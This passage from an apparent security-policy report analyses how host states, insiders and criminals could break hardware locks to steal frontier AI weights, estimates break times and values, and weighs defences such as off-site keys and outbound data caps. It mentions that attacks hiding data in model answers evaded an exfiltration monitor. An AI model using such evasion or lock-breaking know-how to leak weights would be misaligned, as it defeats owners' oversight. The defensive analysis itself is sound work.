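OpenAI does not list China as a place where it stores ChatGPT data or runs models. China is therefore more likely to attack American weights as a foreign intelligence service, or by helping another host, than as the host itself. A Gulf state without a laboratory could send a few chips to a partner that has one. Just Security mentions US concern about the UAE's relationship with China and G42's reported ties to Huawei. Those concerns are mainly about access to chips and technology, and there is no public evidence that the UAE has tried to extract a tenant's weights or helped anyone else do so.

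| Host | Domestic chip industry | American frontier models on site | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Designs its own accelerators; manufacturing trails the leaders | None that OpenAI lists | The models, and American vendors' secrets |
| South Korea | Leading-edge logic and memory | OpenAI plans to run models there | Vendors' secrets |
| UAE | Little | Models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Chip specialists, and vendors' secrets |

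### What the host may still lack

Most host states have no legal power over NVIDIA, the accelerator's vendor, so they probably can't get its internal design documents or firmware signing keys without stealing them. A signing key might let a state load its own firmware and break the lock within days. Without a key, the state has to find a flaw, which takes longer if it doesn't have the design documents.

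A domestic chip industry only partly makes up for this. Samsung's engineers know how to make advanced chips, but that doesn't give them the plans for a chip that NVIDIA designed and TSMC manufactured. The United States is in a stronger position than any other host, because NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American.

The host may also lack the file key. If an outside service holds it, the state can't load the model just by starting a seized server. A server seized while running is more useful, because it has already received the key and decrypted the weights. The state can attack that server for as long as it keeps the power on.

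These gaps slow a host down, but past experience suggests they won't stop it. For *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed 18 experts about ways to check compliance with AI rules. One hardware specialist told them that security researchers had broken every hardware security module they had got hold of. This is one person's account, and researchers hear less about failed attempts. But Baker and colleagues also mention a graduate student with a laptop who broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities that Intel reported for 2024 across its own and AMD's protection technologies.

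According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, vendors did not build current trusted execution environments to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. A host state is well placed to carry out such an attack.

### Estimated times

The estimates below count time from the day the state begins work on a chip generation. To calculate the value left, we assume that the owner installs the model that same day and that the model's value halves every six months.

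| Type of accelerator | Host with a chip industry | Value left | Host without one | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's commercial designs, first break | 1 to 9 months | 35% to 89% | 2 to 18 months | 13% to 79% |
| Built to resist physical attack, first break | 1 to 4 years | 0.4% to 25% | 18 months to 5 years | 0.1% to 13% |
| Either type, repeat break | 1 day to 2 weeks | 95% to nearly 100% | 1 day to 2 weeks | 95% to nearly 100% |

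The earlier estimate for commercial accelerators was 3 to 12 months for a foreign service's top-priority operation. For the host state, the lower end falls to one or two months because it can use the published attack on a genuine server in the approved building. It still has to adapt the method to the owner's software.

The upper end falls to nine months for a host with a chip industry, which can test several approaches at once on chips that cost it nothing. It can't fall much further, because many experiments have to be run one after another. A host without a chip industry may need a year and a half to hire specialists, train them and learn from its mistakes. If a capable partner does the work, the time needed would be closer to that of a host with a chip industry.

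The estimates for physically resistant chips are again much less certain. The one-year lower limit assumes the host's engineers find a flaw fairly quickly, but a flaw planted at the factory could reduce the time to days. A good design could hold for more than five years.

### If the state seizes the data centre openly

Suppose a diplomatic crisis leads the host state to take over a data centre. The owner finds out at once, stops sending new models and sets the key service to reject every request from the site. The models already there don't change, but the owner and its competitors keep releasing better ones elsewhere.

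The state must now decide whether to keep the servers running. If it switches them off, the readable weights disappear from memory and the machines need the key service again to reload them. If it leaves them on, it can keep using the model and get some of the benefit at once, but it needs steady power and cooling, and a single failure could end its access.

A war would make that difficult. According to Brookings, Iranian drone strikes on March 1, 2026 damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, interrupted their power and set off fire-suppression systems that caused water damage. Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE were still offline months later, according to Just Security. A host that seized a data centre during a war could be left with encrypted files and water-damaged accelerators.

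Suppose the newest model on site is two months old when the state takes over, and the value of its weights halves every six months. If the state breaks the lock in three months, the weights still have 56% of their original value. The figure falls to 20% if it takes 12 months and 5% if it takes 24. Delays beyond that make little difference to the owner because most of the value has gone.

A large team may speed this up. Petrie and Aarne think a state openly breaking an agreement might assign thousands of technical experts to find flaws, compared with hundreds in a secret operation. The state would also no longer have to hide damaged chips or keep the data centre running normally.

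A state that plans ahead can do much better by studying the same type of chip for years, using accelerators it bought legally, and seizing the data centre only once it has a reliable method. If the attack then took a week, the two-month-old weights would still have 77% of their value.

### If the state breaks the lock in secret

In a secret break, the host state studies a few chips while the data centre operates normally. The owner doesn't know anything is wrong, so it keeps installing its newest models. Once the state has a method, it can unlock each new model soon after the model arrives.

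The number of models exposed depends on how long the owner keeps using the same chip generation for frontier work. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI analysis suggesting that an old generation stops being useful for developing frontier models 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. Suppose a cautious owner moves on three and a half years after the chip's launch, having installed a new model at launch and every six months before moving on, for a total of seven models. Suppose also that the state starts work on launch day and needs two weeks for each repeat break.

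| Time to the first break | Open seizure at launch: value left in the one frozen model | Secret break: models opened within two weeks of installation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 71% | 6 of 7 |
| 12 months | 25% | 5 of 7 |
| 24 months | 6% | 3 of 7 |
| 36 months | 2% | 1 of 7 |
| 60 months | 0.1% | None |

If the state first breaks the lock at 24 months, an open seizure gives it one model that has lost 94% of its value, while a secret break gives it three models that have each lost only about 5%. Between these secret thefts, the newest model the state can read always keeps at least 47% of its original value. A lock that looks strong enough to deter an open seizure can therefore still fail to protect against a host that breaks it in secret and keeps stealing new models.

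The result changes if the owner replaces the chips before the first break. At 60 months the secret break exposes no new models, because the owner installed the last one on the old chips at month 36. The state can still open that model, but after two years it retains only 6% of its value. An owner can therefore limit the damage by moving new models to newer chips, although it won't know when the state is about to succeed. A host that has experience with one generation of chips may also need less time to break the next.

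A state could also combine the two approaches by secretly reading each new model for years, then seizing the accelerators during a crisis, when it no longer cares about being caught. It would then have an up-to-date model and a lot of hardware to run it on.

### How the host might be caught

A secret operation has to stay hidden from the owner, the data centre's staff, foreign intelligence services and any inspectors. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, partly because these need no new technology. They caution that the results depend on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

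An operation against a few chips can involve few people. Suppose each participant has a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is then about 78% a year with 300 participants and about 10% with 20. Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, so 20 people could plausibly share such a secret.

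Inspections of randomly chosen chips have the same weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices to catch tampering during production. If 1,000 devices in a batch are compromised, the chance of catching at least one is about 63%. If inspectors sampled chips in a data centre at the same rate, they would have only a 2.5% chance of finding at least one of 25 chips that the state had opened, and a 0.1% chance if it had opened one.

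Inspectors could count every chip instead, but the state might report the missing ones as lost or broken. A site with 10,000 H100s would replace about 82 a year at the rate seen in the American supercomputing centre. Another 25 missing chips might pass unnoticed unless the inspectors asked to see the broken ones. An attack through the wires of a server's memory is harder to find afterwards because it need not destroy anything. A camera watching the server would be more likely to catch it.

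### What an international agreement would change

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members could require advanced chips to have security features that make models hard to steal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests a device that encrypts weights before they leave it, possibly so that only certain other devices can decrypt them.

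Such an agreement could give inspectors a legal right to enter the building, which an ordinary commercial tenant might not have. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't need to be unbreakable, as long as a state that attacks its own chips leaves evidence for inspectors to find. International inspectors monitor nuclear sites in a similar way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that tamper-evident chips are one to five years away and warns that they only help if someone enforces the rules.

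This approach suits an agreement that limits how much computing a country does. If inspectors discover a violation after six months, the other members can still make the country stop. But returning stolen weights doesn't undo the theft, because the thief can keep a copy. Once the theft is discovered, the owner can move to other chips and other states can punish the host, but the host still has every model it has already unlocked.

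Deterrence therefore depends on what the host would lose. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the country is investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI infrastructure at home and in the United States, including a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. If the UAE were caught stealing weights, it could lose its new export status, its supply of American chips and the campus's expected tenants.

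Suppose that being caught would cost the host state $20 billion, and that each new model is worth $1 billion to it when installed. If the state openly seizes a model and takes 12 months to open it, the model is worth only $250 million by then, so the seizure makes no financial sense. If the state instead breaks the lock secretly after 12 months, it gains five new models worth about $4.7 billion in total, which justifies the risk if the chance of being caught is below about 24%. The $4.7 billion figure somewhat overstates the gain, since each new model makes the previous ones less useful.

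The cost of the attack hardly affects this calculation. Even the hardest attack on a commercial accelerator costs an estimated $7 million, while a 10% chance of losing $20 billion is an expected loss of $2 billion. The threat of losing future chips and customers may protect the weights from a host state better than the lock does.

That threat weakens in a crisis. A state already at war with the owner's country, or under sanctions, has less to lose. Its government may also value a few months with a frontier model far more than it would in peacetime, particularly for cyberattacks. If the owner had been relying on the host's good behaviour, only the lock would then protect the weights, and the host may have spent years learning how to break it.

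## What can the owner of the weights do to gain time?

A thief can work on the file, the key and the method of attack at once, so the owner gains time only by slowing whichever takes longest. The gang in the earlier example needed two months to copy the file but ten to develop a method. If the owner doubles the copying time, the gang still finishes at the same time. Once somebody publishes a method, copying becomes the slowest step, and doubling the copying time delays the gang by two months.

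The table shows which part of the problem each measure changes. The entries are judgements.

| Measure | What it mainly changes | Attackers it slows | Attackers it does not slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys held off site and released per session | Repeat break | Burglars; a host state that seizes servers openly | Employees who can release keys; a host working in secret |
| Keys erased on tampering | First and repeat break | Anyone who has to open or disturb the chip | Employees who can release keys; attackers who go through the server processor |
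| Limits on outgoing data | Chance of getting an encrypted copy | Remote hackers of every class | A host or technician who can carry out the drives |
| Earlier chip replacement | First break, which the attacker has to repeat | Foreign services and hosts that break chips in secret | Insiders; anyone whose method also works on the new chip |
| Bounties before deployment | First break | Gangs and services that would have found the same flaws | Insiders; states with methods nobody else knows |
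| Newest models kept out of exposed sites | Value left | Host states and local technicians | Thieves who attack the owner's other sites |

### Keys held off site

If an outside service holds the file key, a stolen accelerator can't decrypt the weights on its own. NVIDIA uses this arrangement in a reference design for companies that want to run someone else's model on their own premises. The model arrives encrypted, and the model's owner keeps exclusive control of the weights. But the customer has the same physical access to the servers as a host state would.

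The owner can limit how long each release of the key lasts. If a server receives the key once and then runs for months, a host that seizes it can spend those months attacking its memory. The owner could instead make the server renew its permission every day and wipe the weights if no renewal arrives. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through chips, describes a similar scheme, in which a licence lets a chip do a fixed amount of work before it needs another. Daily renewal would leave the host one day with each running server, provided the host can't stop the server's clock. But a long outage at the key service would also cut off paying customers.

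Short sessions do little against a host that attacks in secret, because the owner sees nothing wrong and keeps renewing the key, so the host can try again the next day. They also don't stop an employee who can change the release policy, so the owner must also limit how many people have that power. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data.

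### Keys erased on tampering

Some hardware security modules already delete their keys when sensors detect an intrusion. The sensors may be a fine electrical mesh around the device, or a radio that detects changes in the reflections inside the enclosure. Designers could go further and make the chip destroy itself.

Erasing the keys makes failed attempts expensive. The faults that opened the Xbox One worked about once in 10,000 attempts, and Gaasedelen could restart the console after each failure. If one failure in 100 had erased the keys, the same attack would have used up about 100 chips, or $4 million at the assumed $40,000 per accelerator. That loss would hurt a foreign service far more than a host state that had seized thousands of chips.

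False alarms are a serious problem for the owner. If each accelerator wrongly erased its keys once every ten years, a site with 10,000 accelerators would have nearly three false alarms a day, and each could interrupt a model that runs across many chips. Heat is another problem, because designers developed most of these protections for smartcards and other low-power devices. An accelerator's enclosure has to let out hundreds of watts of heat without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. The enclosure also keeps the owner's technicians from repairing what is inside.

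Sensors that need electricity stop working when the power is off, which is when the Berlin team read the keys from the 20 nm FPGA. The owner could fit a battery to keep the chips powered, even during shipping. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also describes an enclosure that needs no battery. The device derives its key from tiny manufacturing irregularities in the enclosure, so cutting the enclosure open destroys the key.

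None of this would have stopped TEE.fail, which works outside the accelerator. The protection has to cover every place where readable weights or keys exist.

### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic began limiting outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The weights are a very large file, so a thief copying them creates unusual traffic that security systems can detect and block. By August 2026, the company had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

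Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to cap the rate at which data leaves the site, so that copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the theft. How well this works depends on how much legitimate data the site sends. If each token is four bytes, a research site that produces a thousand tokens a second needs to send only 4 kilobytes a second, and at that rate a terabyte would take about eight years. A commercial site that produces a million tokens a second sends a terabyte in under three days, and a thief who could hide data in a tenth of that traffic would copy a terabyte in a month.

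The owner can lower the cap by sending less data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a study of text compression, proposes compressing the model's answers, since text generally compresses more than weights do. It also suggests having the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model, which writes the full reply for the user. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning from its output before the output leaves the protected area.

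A cap on outbound data needs a wide safety margin. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compressing the weights could cut an attacker's transfer time from months to days.

A cap on outgoing data barely protects the file key, because the key is so small. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a monitor that looks for data hidden in a model's answers. Some attacks that hid a few hundredths of a bit in each token escaped detection for 250 answers. At an assumed 0.03 bits per token, stealing a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, but stealing a 256-bit key would take only about 8,500, or roughly 6,400 words. A cap therefore works best against a thief who doesn't yet have the encrypted file.

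Anthropic has described its limits on outgoing data more openly than any other developer, but it doesn't expect them to stop a state. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's own document, lists ten controls, including these limits and approval by two people for access to weights. The controls are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders and states that combine previously unknown flaws, and says no frontier developer can yet stop these attackers.

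### Earlier replacement of chips

Moving new models to a new chip generation can force an attacker to start again. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* assumes that accelerators last about three years or that owners upgrade every two years, and argues that this turnover already limits the damage from a successful attack.

In the earlier example of a secret break by the host state, the owner installed models on one chip generation for three and a half years. After a first break at 24 months, the host could open three of the seven models within two weeks of installation. An owner who switched to a new chip generation after two years would install only four models on the old chips, and the host could open none of them within two weeks. It could still open the last one while that model had almost half its value. If the first break took 12 months, switching after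 two years would reduce the number opened within two weeks from five of seven to two of four.

Replacing 10,000 accelerators at $40,000 each costs $400 million, but the owner can keep using the old ones for older models, which are less worth stealing. Developers also have a commercial reason to move their best models to newer chips. According to VentureBeat, a rack of NVIDIA's Rubin chips can do 2.5 times as many calculations per second as a Blackwell rack when running a model.

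This assumes that the new generation fixes the flaw. TEE.fail also affects Intel's newer Xeon 6 processors, so buying servers with those processors would not have forced the attacker to start again. Before moving its models, an owner should check which known attacks still work on the new hardware.

The survey also recommends using chips of many different designs, so that one method of attack works on only a fraction of them. That makes sense for rules about how much computing a country does, but it can backfire for weights, which elsiejang1 notes are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. An owner who wants to gain time should put the newest model on fewer kinds of chip.

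### Bounties that find flaws first

The RP2350 challenge showed that offering modest prizes can uncover flaws in a chip that its maker believed was secure. The best time to hold such a challenge for an accelerator is while the vendor can still change the silicon.

Finding and fixing some of a chip's flaws helps even if others remain. For example, a chip might have four exploitable flaws, each of which would take an attacker 24 months on average to find, with the same chance every month. As in the earlier example of four teams, the attacker would find the first flaw after six months on average. If the model's value halves every six months, an expected 59% of it would be left by then. If bounty hunters found two of the flaws and the vendor fixed them, the average time would rise to 12 months and the expected value left would fall to 42%.

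Few independent researchers can afford to destroy accelerators, so the vendor would have to lend them chips and share its documentation. It would also have to keep the findings secret until it had fixed the flaws, because a criminal gang could use a published method on chips already in use. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes bounties for flaws in its misuse filters and its security, but developers can't run a similar programme for chips alone, because only the vendor can repair them.

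Bounties are a poor substitute for testing against a state's attack. *AI Security Priorities* says that no commercial testing service can fully simulate an OC5 operation. Its experts ranked standards for elite testing as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security, though some of its authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells such tests. Nevo proposes that American intelligence and military cyber agencies attack important AI systems every quarter, using methods that private testers can't use, and that the government maintain laboratories for attacking AI hardware. A chip that survived such attacks would provide some of the direct evidence that current locks lack.

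### Newest models kept out of exposed sites

Delaying a model's arrival at an exposed site protects it even if the lock fails on the first day. If a model's value halves every six months, one that arrives six months after release has lost half its value. A host that then takes three months to break the lock gets 35% of the original value, compared with 71% if the model had arrived on release day. The owner would get the same benefit from a lock that took six months longer to break.

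But the delay also hurts customers. For the seven models compared earlier, an open-weight model caught up after a median of 7.4 months. Customers at a site that received its models six months late would therefore be only about six weeks ahead of free alternatives. If the delay were long enough to make theft pointless, customers would have little reason to pay for the model.

The owner can avoid exposing the weights abroad by keeping them in a safer country and sending only the answers. That works for many customers, but not for those whose contracts or laws require local processing, as some in the UAE do. This arrangement also leaves less work for the expensive accelerators at the exposed site. IAPS expects developers to build many data centres outside the West anyway because power and permits are scarce at home. It also says that building security in from the start is cheaper than adding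 it later, and that some features can't be added later at all.

### What does not help

A longer cipher key gains the owner almost no time, because a thief will steal the key instead of guessing it. At the leak rate assumed earlier, one bit per second, doubling the key to 512 bits would add about four minutes to the theft.

Changing the key doesn't protect an encrypted copy that a thief already has, because the old key still decrypts it. The owner would have to destroy every copy of the old key before the thief got one. If particular accelerators can decrypt the file on their own, the owner would have to track and physically destroy every one of them.

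Changing keys regularly helps against future theft, because a key that a thief extracts this week won't open a copy stolen next month.

### The secure weight module

The secure weight module would enforce several of these protections in one device. *AI Security Priorities*, to which more than 20 leaders and specialists contributed, ranks the module eighth in importance. It ranks confidential computing, which vendors already sell, fourth.

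Today's protected modes rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The owner could instead keep the weights in a simpler module, which would have no operating system and would accept only a few fixed commands, such as a request to answer a prompt. In one proposed design, the weights sit in a store that the owner can write to only once. Prompts and intermediate results use a separate memory, and fixed circuits between the two prevent weights from leaking across. Another circuit checks for invalid operations. Engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that parts of such a simple device are secure, which is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU.

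Such a module would mainly make the first break take longer. The attacker could no longer take the cheap route through the server's processor and would have to defeat the sealed device, so the earlier estimate of 18 months to five years for physically resistant accelerators seems a reasonable guide. The module would delay foreign services and host states the most. An insider could still steal the weights before they went into the module, because the owner has to train the model somewhere else.

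The hardest unsolved problem is that a model's answers always reveal something about how it works, so a rival can train an imitation on them even if the weights are locked to the chip. Cryptographers spent decades proving that the operations of a bank's hardware security module don't reveal its key. No comparable research exists for AI models. The owner could set the module to add noise to the model's answers or withhold its reasoning, but this may make the model less useful to honest customers. Making imitation harder could also push rivals towards stealing the weights, as Anthropic's August risk report warns.

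*AI Security Priorities* says a practical module should slow a model by less than about 10%, which nobody has yet shown to be achievable. It cites estimates from leading firms that tamper protection strong enough to resist state attackers is 18 months to four years away. The complete module is probably "several years away from production readiness". No public estimate of its price seems to exist. Owners will probably have to protect several more generations of models without it.

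### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's August 2026 design protects the whole building instead of relying on a new chip. It uses the separated parts and one-way links described earlier, and it leaves out every feature the facility doesn't need. Because it relies on proven technologies, it could be ready sooner than the secure weight module.

Much of the design's benefit would come from making the encrypted file and the provisioned chips harder to reach. A remote hacker would have few connections to exploit, and a technician would have fewer chances to work on a server alone. The design would protect less against the state that controls the building, so an owner should choose a building in a country the owner trusts.

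This security makes a data centre much less convenient to use. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer, who works at RAND, and Young (2026) describe a facility meant to resist state attackers. It has no networking, runs fixed software on custom equipment, and keeps few people on site. Users have to accept delays and periods when the system is unavailable. Comer and Young found that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside", so owners probably can't get the same protection by upgrading the sites they already have.

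Restrictions like these would also make training difficult. Thiergart and colleagues propose similar rules, under which staff would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives. This might rule out training one model across several data centres.

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and says they are unlikely to be built without government support. Nevo recommends starting with small pilots that run models but don't train them. These would presumably cost far less, and could be used in an emergency to secure a model that turned out to be unexpectedly dangerous. RAND also wants work to begin on detailed designs and prototypes. The individual technologies are proven, but engineers still have to show that they can combine them in a working data centre that keeps out state attackers.

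## Does faster AI progress favour the attacker or the lock?

Faster AI progress makes stolen weights go out of date sooner, so the lock doesn't have to hold as long. But AI tools also take over some of the skilled work of breaking a chip, so the lock fails sooner. Faster progress probably favours the attacker on chips already in data centres, because nobody can repair their circuits. Chips may do better if designers test them with the same tools before manufacture.

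### Break time divided by half-life

Under the half-life rule, the share of value left when the lock opens depends only on the ratio of the break time T to the half-life h:

Share left = 2^(−T/h)

If the break time and the half-life both halve, their ratio stays the same and so does the share. The table starts from an assumed break time of 12 months and a half-life of six months.

| What changes | Break time | Half-life | Ratio | Value left |
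|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | 6 months | 2 | 25% |
| Both halve | 6 months | 3 months | 2 | 25% |
| Only the half-life halves | 12 months | 3 months | 4 | 6% |
| Only the break time halves | 6 months | 6 months | 1 | 50% |

Faster progress may not shorten the half-life of stolen weights for every thief. A gang that sells access loses out when developers release models faster. But for a gang that wants a skill no free model has, the weights keep their value until open-weight developers catch up, and they are several months behind. If closed developers speed up and open-weight developers don't, the stolen weights keep their value for longer.

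### What AI speeds up

Attackers often have to work out how a chip is designed before they can break it. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) tested AI on the last part of that job. AI agents turned netlists, which list a circuit's logic gates and their connections, into readable design code. Each agent rewrote one piece, and a separate tool proved that the rewrite behaved exactly like the original.

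This worked for 17 of 21 combinations of AI model and circuit, compared with six when a model received the whole netlist at once. The median cost was under a dollar with a cheap model. The final version recovered circuits of up to 4,909 gates, and an earlier version recovered one with 20,794. An accelerator has billions of transistors, but an attacker needs to understand only the part that handles the keys.

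Disguising a circuit without changing what it does gave little protection, since the method still succeeded in 35 of 39 runs on disguised circuits. The team also tested circuits that work properly only with a secret key of 8 or 16 bits. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 guessed the key in 69 of 120 attempts. Efe and colleagues note that an attacker can't tell which guesses are right without a working chip, but someone who has bought an accelerator has one.

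AI also speeds up firmware analysis. TechRadar reported that a security engineer used Claude Opus to reverse engineer five computer accessories, with 13 hours of AI work and just under 100 prompts. In Phan (2026), *Codex Hacked a Samsung TV*, researchers working with OpenAI gave its coding agent the firmware source code for a television and limited access to the device, and the agent took full control of it. NVIDIA's firmware would be harder to attack because it is mostly closed.

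The security company Bishop Fox found that Claude had a senior researcher's technical knowledge of firmware but couldn't tell when it was stuck. One good question from a person was enough for it to make progress again, but a gang with no specialist might not know what to ask.

#### Finding the right fault

Fault injection is largely a search for the right voltage, timing and pulse length. *GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learns from each failed attempt, for example by distinguishing a crash from a wrong answer. On test boards running encryption and control-flow programs, the software found a useful fault in 2 to 85 times fewer attempts than existing methods. It succeeded on a password check that the other methods did not break within 5,000 attempts.

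The researchers work for Keysight, which sells the platform, and they tested three boards of the same model. Even so, the savings could be large on a harder chip. Gaasedelen needed millions of trial runs to find the right timing for the Xbox One, and an 85-fold reduction would cut a million runs to about 12,000.

In a more dramatic example, a conversation with ChatGPT led to a successful fault on a chip within seven minutes, after six weeks of failed attempts, according to a summary of hardware security specialist Adam Laurie's talk *AI go Beep Boop!* (2026). This is one anecdote, and a single good suggestion can save a lot of time when someone has been looking in the wrong place.

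#### Side channels

The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) concludes that AI agents reduce the expertise and cost that side-channel attacks require. The best recent evidence comes from phones. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI to find 39 previously unreported measurements that let an iPhone app infer what else the phone is doing. Its system used these and known measurements to identify with 98.1% accuracy which of 100 apps was open.

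But the attacking app took all its measurements through software. Xu and colleagues excluded power use and electromagnetic emissions, which they say would require different measurement methods. Someone attacking an accelerator's device key would probably need to measure these.

### The attack on 1024-bit RSA

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published two results on 1024-bit keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. Keys of that length are obsolete, and Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, so the findings don't directly threaten a well-designed lock. They are more useful as evidence of how AI changes the work of an attack.

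In the first result, an attacker forges a signature without learning the private key, by sending chosen data to a signing device and using the replies. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that two AI agents did this in under four days. They were repeating another group's experiment, published in September, which had taken five months, and they cut the computing needed from 1,380 core-years (years of running one processor core) to 391.

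The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and fixed their own bugs. Most of the saving came from better code and organisation. The difference in calendar time exaggerates what AI contributed, because the agents had up to 300,000 cores and a simulated signing device, while the earlier group used a real hardware security module.

The attack also needs about four billion replies from the signing device. At an assumed rate of 1,000 a second from a real device, collecting them would take 46 days, however quickly an agent wrote the code.

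DeepMind's other large figures are theoretical. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) explains that a new method for forging signatures on short inputs should be about 1,600 times better than the previous best, and that another method should reduce the work of breaking each additional key about 30-fold when an attacker targets many at once. According to Antipov, nobody has yet implemented the many-key method, and preparing it would take about as much work as breaking one key. A chip attack is similar in that most of the cost is in the first break.

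AI has also found flaws in newer cryptography. An Anthropic researcher working with the company's Mythos Preview model found an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research*, from Security Affairs, puts the cost of using the model at about $100,000. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US government's standards competition the next day. They could act that quickly because HAWK was still only a candidate, whereas the owner of 10,000 accelerators couldn't withdraw them in a day.

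### What still takes a laboratory

To recover a chip's design, engineers remove its package, strip the silicon layer by layer and photograph each layer through an electron microscope. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on this process and on analysing the resulting designs. The equipment can cost millions of dollars. Mistakes in stripping a layer can't be undone, so a perfect result takes several samples of the same chip.

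AI already helps identify wires and transistors in the photographs, but software trained on one chip often does badly on another. Karadağ and colleagues expect people will still have to correct the results by hand. Only four of the papers dealt with the kind of transistor introduced at 22 nm, and none with its successor, so there is little published work on modern chips for training AI tools.

| Part of the attack | What AI shortens | What still takes physical time |
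|---|---|---|
| Understanding the design | Reading firmware and turning gates into readable code | Stripping and photographing the chip, often several times |
| Finding a fault | Choosing which settings to try next | Making each attempt and restarting the chip |
| Measuring a side channel | Writing the analysis software | Attaching probes and recording enough data |
| Repeating a known attack | Adapting the method to new software | Getting the encrypted file and a provisioned chip |

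How much the total time falls depends on how much of it is desk work. If an attack needs A months of analysis and coding and B months in the laboratory, and AI makes the desk work s times faster, the new break time is:

T = A/s + B

Saarinen estimates that some recent cryptographic programming would have taken five times longer without AI. The next table applies that factor to two attacks. The split between desk and laboratory work is an assumption, and the half-life starts at six months.

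| Attack | Value left without AI | With desk work five times faster | With the half-life also halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the GPU: 7 months of desk work, 5 in the laboratory | 25% | 48% | 23% |
| Through the server processor: 2.5 months of desk work, half a month in the laboratory | 71% | 89% | 79% |

Faster AI progress speeds up the attack but also makes the stolen model lose value sooner. In the GPU attack, these two effects almost cancel out. Even if AI did all the desk work instantly, the laboratory work would still take five months, while the half-life of the model's value could keep falling. If it fell to six weeks, only about 10% of the value would be left after those five months. The attack through the server processor is nearly all desk work, so the thief gains from AI even when the half-life halves.

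A rich attacker, especially a host state with a data centre full of chips, can also shorten the laboratory work by running several instruments at once.

### Chips change more slowly than models

The ratio applies to a model installed on the day the attacker starts work. The risk to later models depends on how long the owner keeps the chips, and faster AI progress may not change that length of time much.

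In the earlier example of a secret break by a host state, a first break at 24 months exposed three of the seven models installed over three and a half years. Suppose AI halves both the break time and the interval between models. The host now breaks the lock at 12 months and can open ten of the 14 models within two weeks of installation. The exposed share rises from 43% to 71%, although the ratio of break time to half-life hasn't changed. The owner would have to replace the chips after 21 months to bring the share back to 43%.

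Vendors can also use AI to remove a chip's design flaws, leaving fewer for attackers to find. Saarinen, who recently designed a processor with AI's help, argues that security will improve because AI "can't find bugs that aren't there". But fixing designs before manufacture won't protect the H100s and Blackwell GPUs already in use, and it works less well against physical attacks, since a laser can disturb a circuit with no design flaws.

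### If AI automates AI research

Suppose a model can do most AI research work, and a developer using it makes progress five times as fast as today. A ten-week lead would then represent about as much progress as a one-year lead does now.

A rival that would need seven months to build an equally capable model itself can start automating its research earlier if it steals the weights before then. The table shows how far behind the rival remains, in months of progress at today's pace, assuming for simplicity that it has as much computing power as the owner and progresses equally fast once it has the model.

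| When the rival opens the weights | Owner's lead at today's pace | Owner's lead at five times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| On the first day | 0 months | 0 months |
| After 1 month | 1 month | 5 months |
| After 3 months | 3 months | 15 months |
| After 7 months, or never | 7 months | 35 months |

If AI progress were five times faster, a three-month lock would preserve a lead worth 15 months of progress at today's pace, instead of three. But if a rival seven months behind stole the model on the first day, the theft would wipe out a lead worth 35 months at today's pace, instead of seven. After seven months the lock adds nothing against this rival, which by then has an equally capable model of its own.

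The example probably overstates the rival's gain, because automated research also needs a lot of computing power. A rival with far fewer accelerators than the owner would keep falling behind even with the same weights.

Automation would also change which thefts are worth attempting. With a six-month half-life, a service that valued the weights at $100 million had reason to try if it expected to finish within about 14 months. If the half-life fell to 1.2 months and nothing else changed, the limit would be under three months. The weights would have to be worth 625 times as much, or $62.5 billion, to restore the 14-month limit. Few gangs could hope to sell them for that, but a government might value them that highly if it believed the first country to automate AI research would gain a lasting military advantage.

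### What evidence would decide it?

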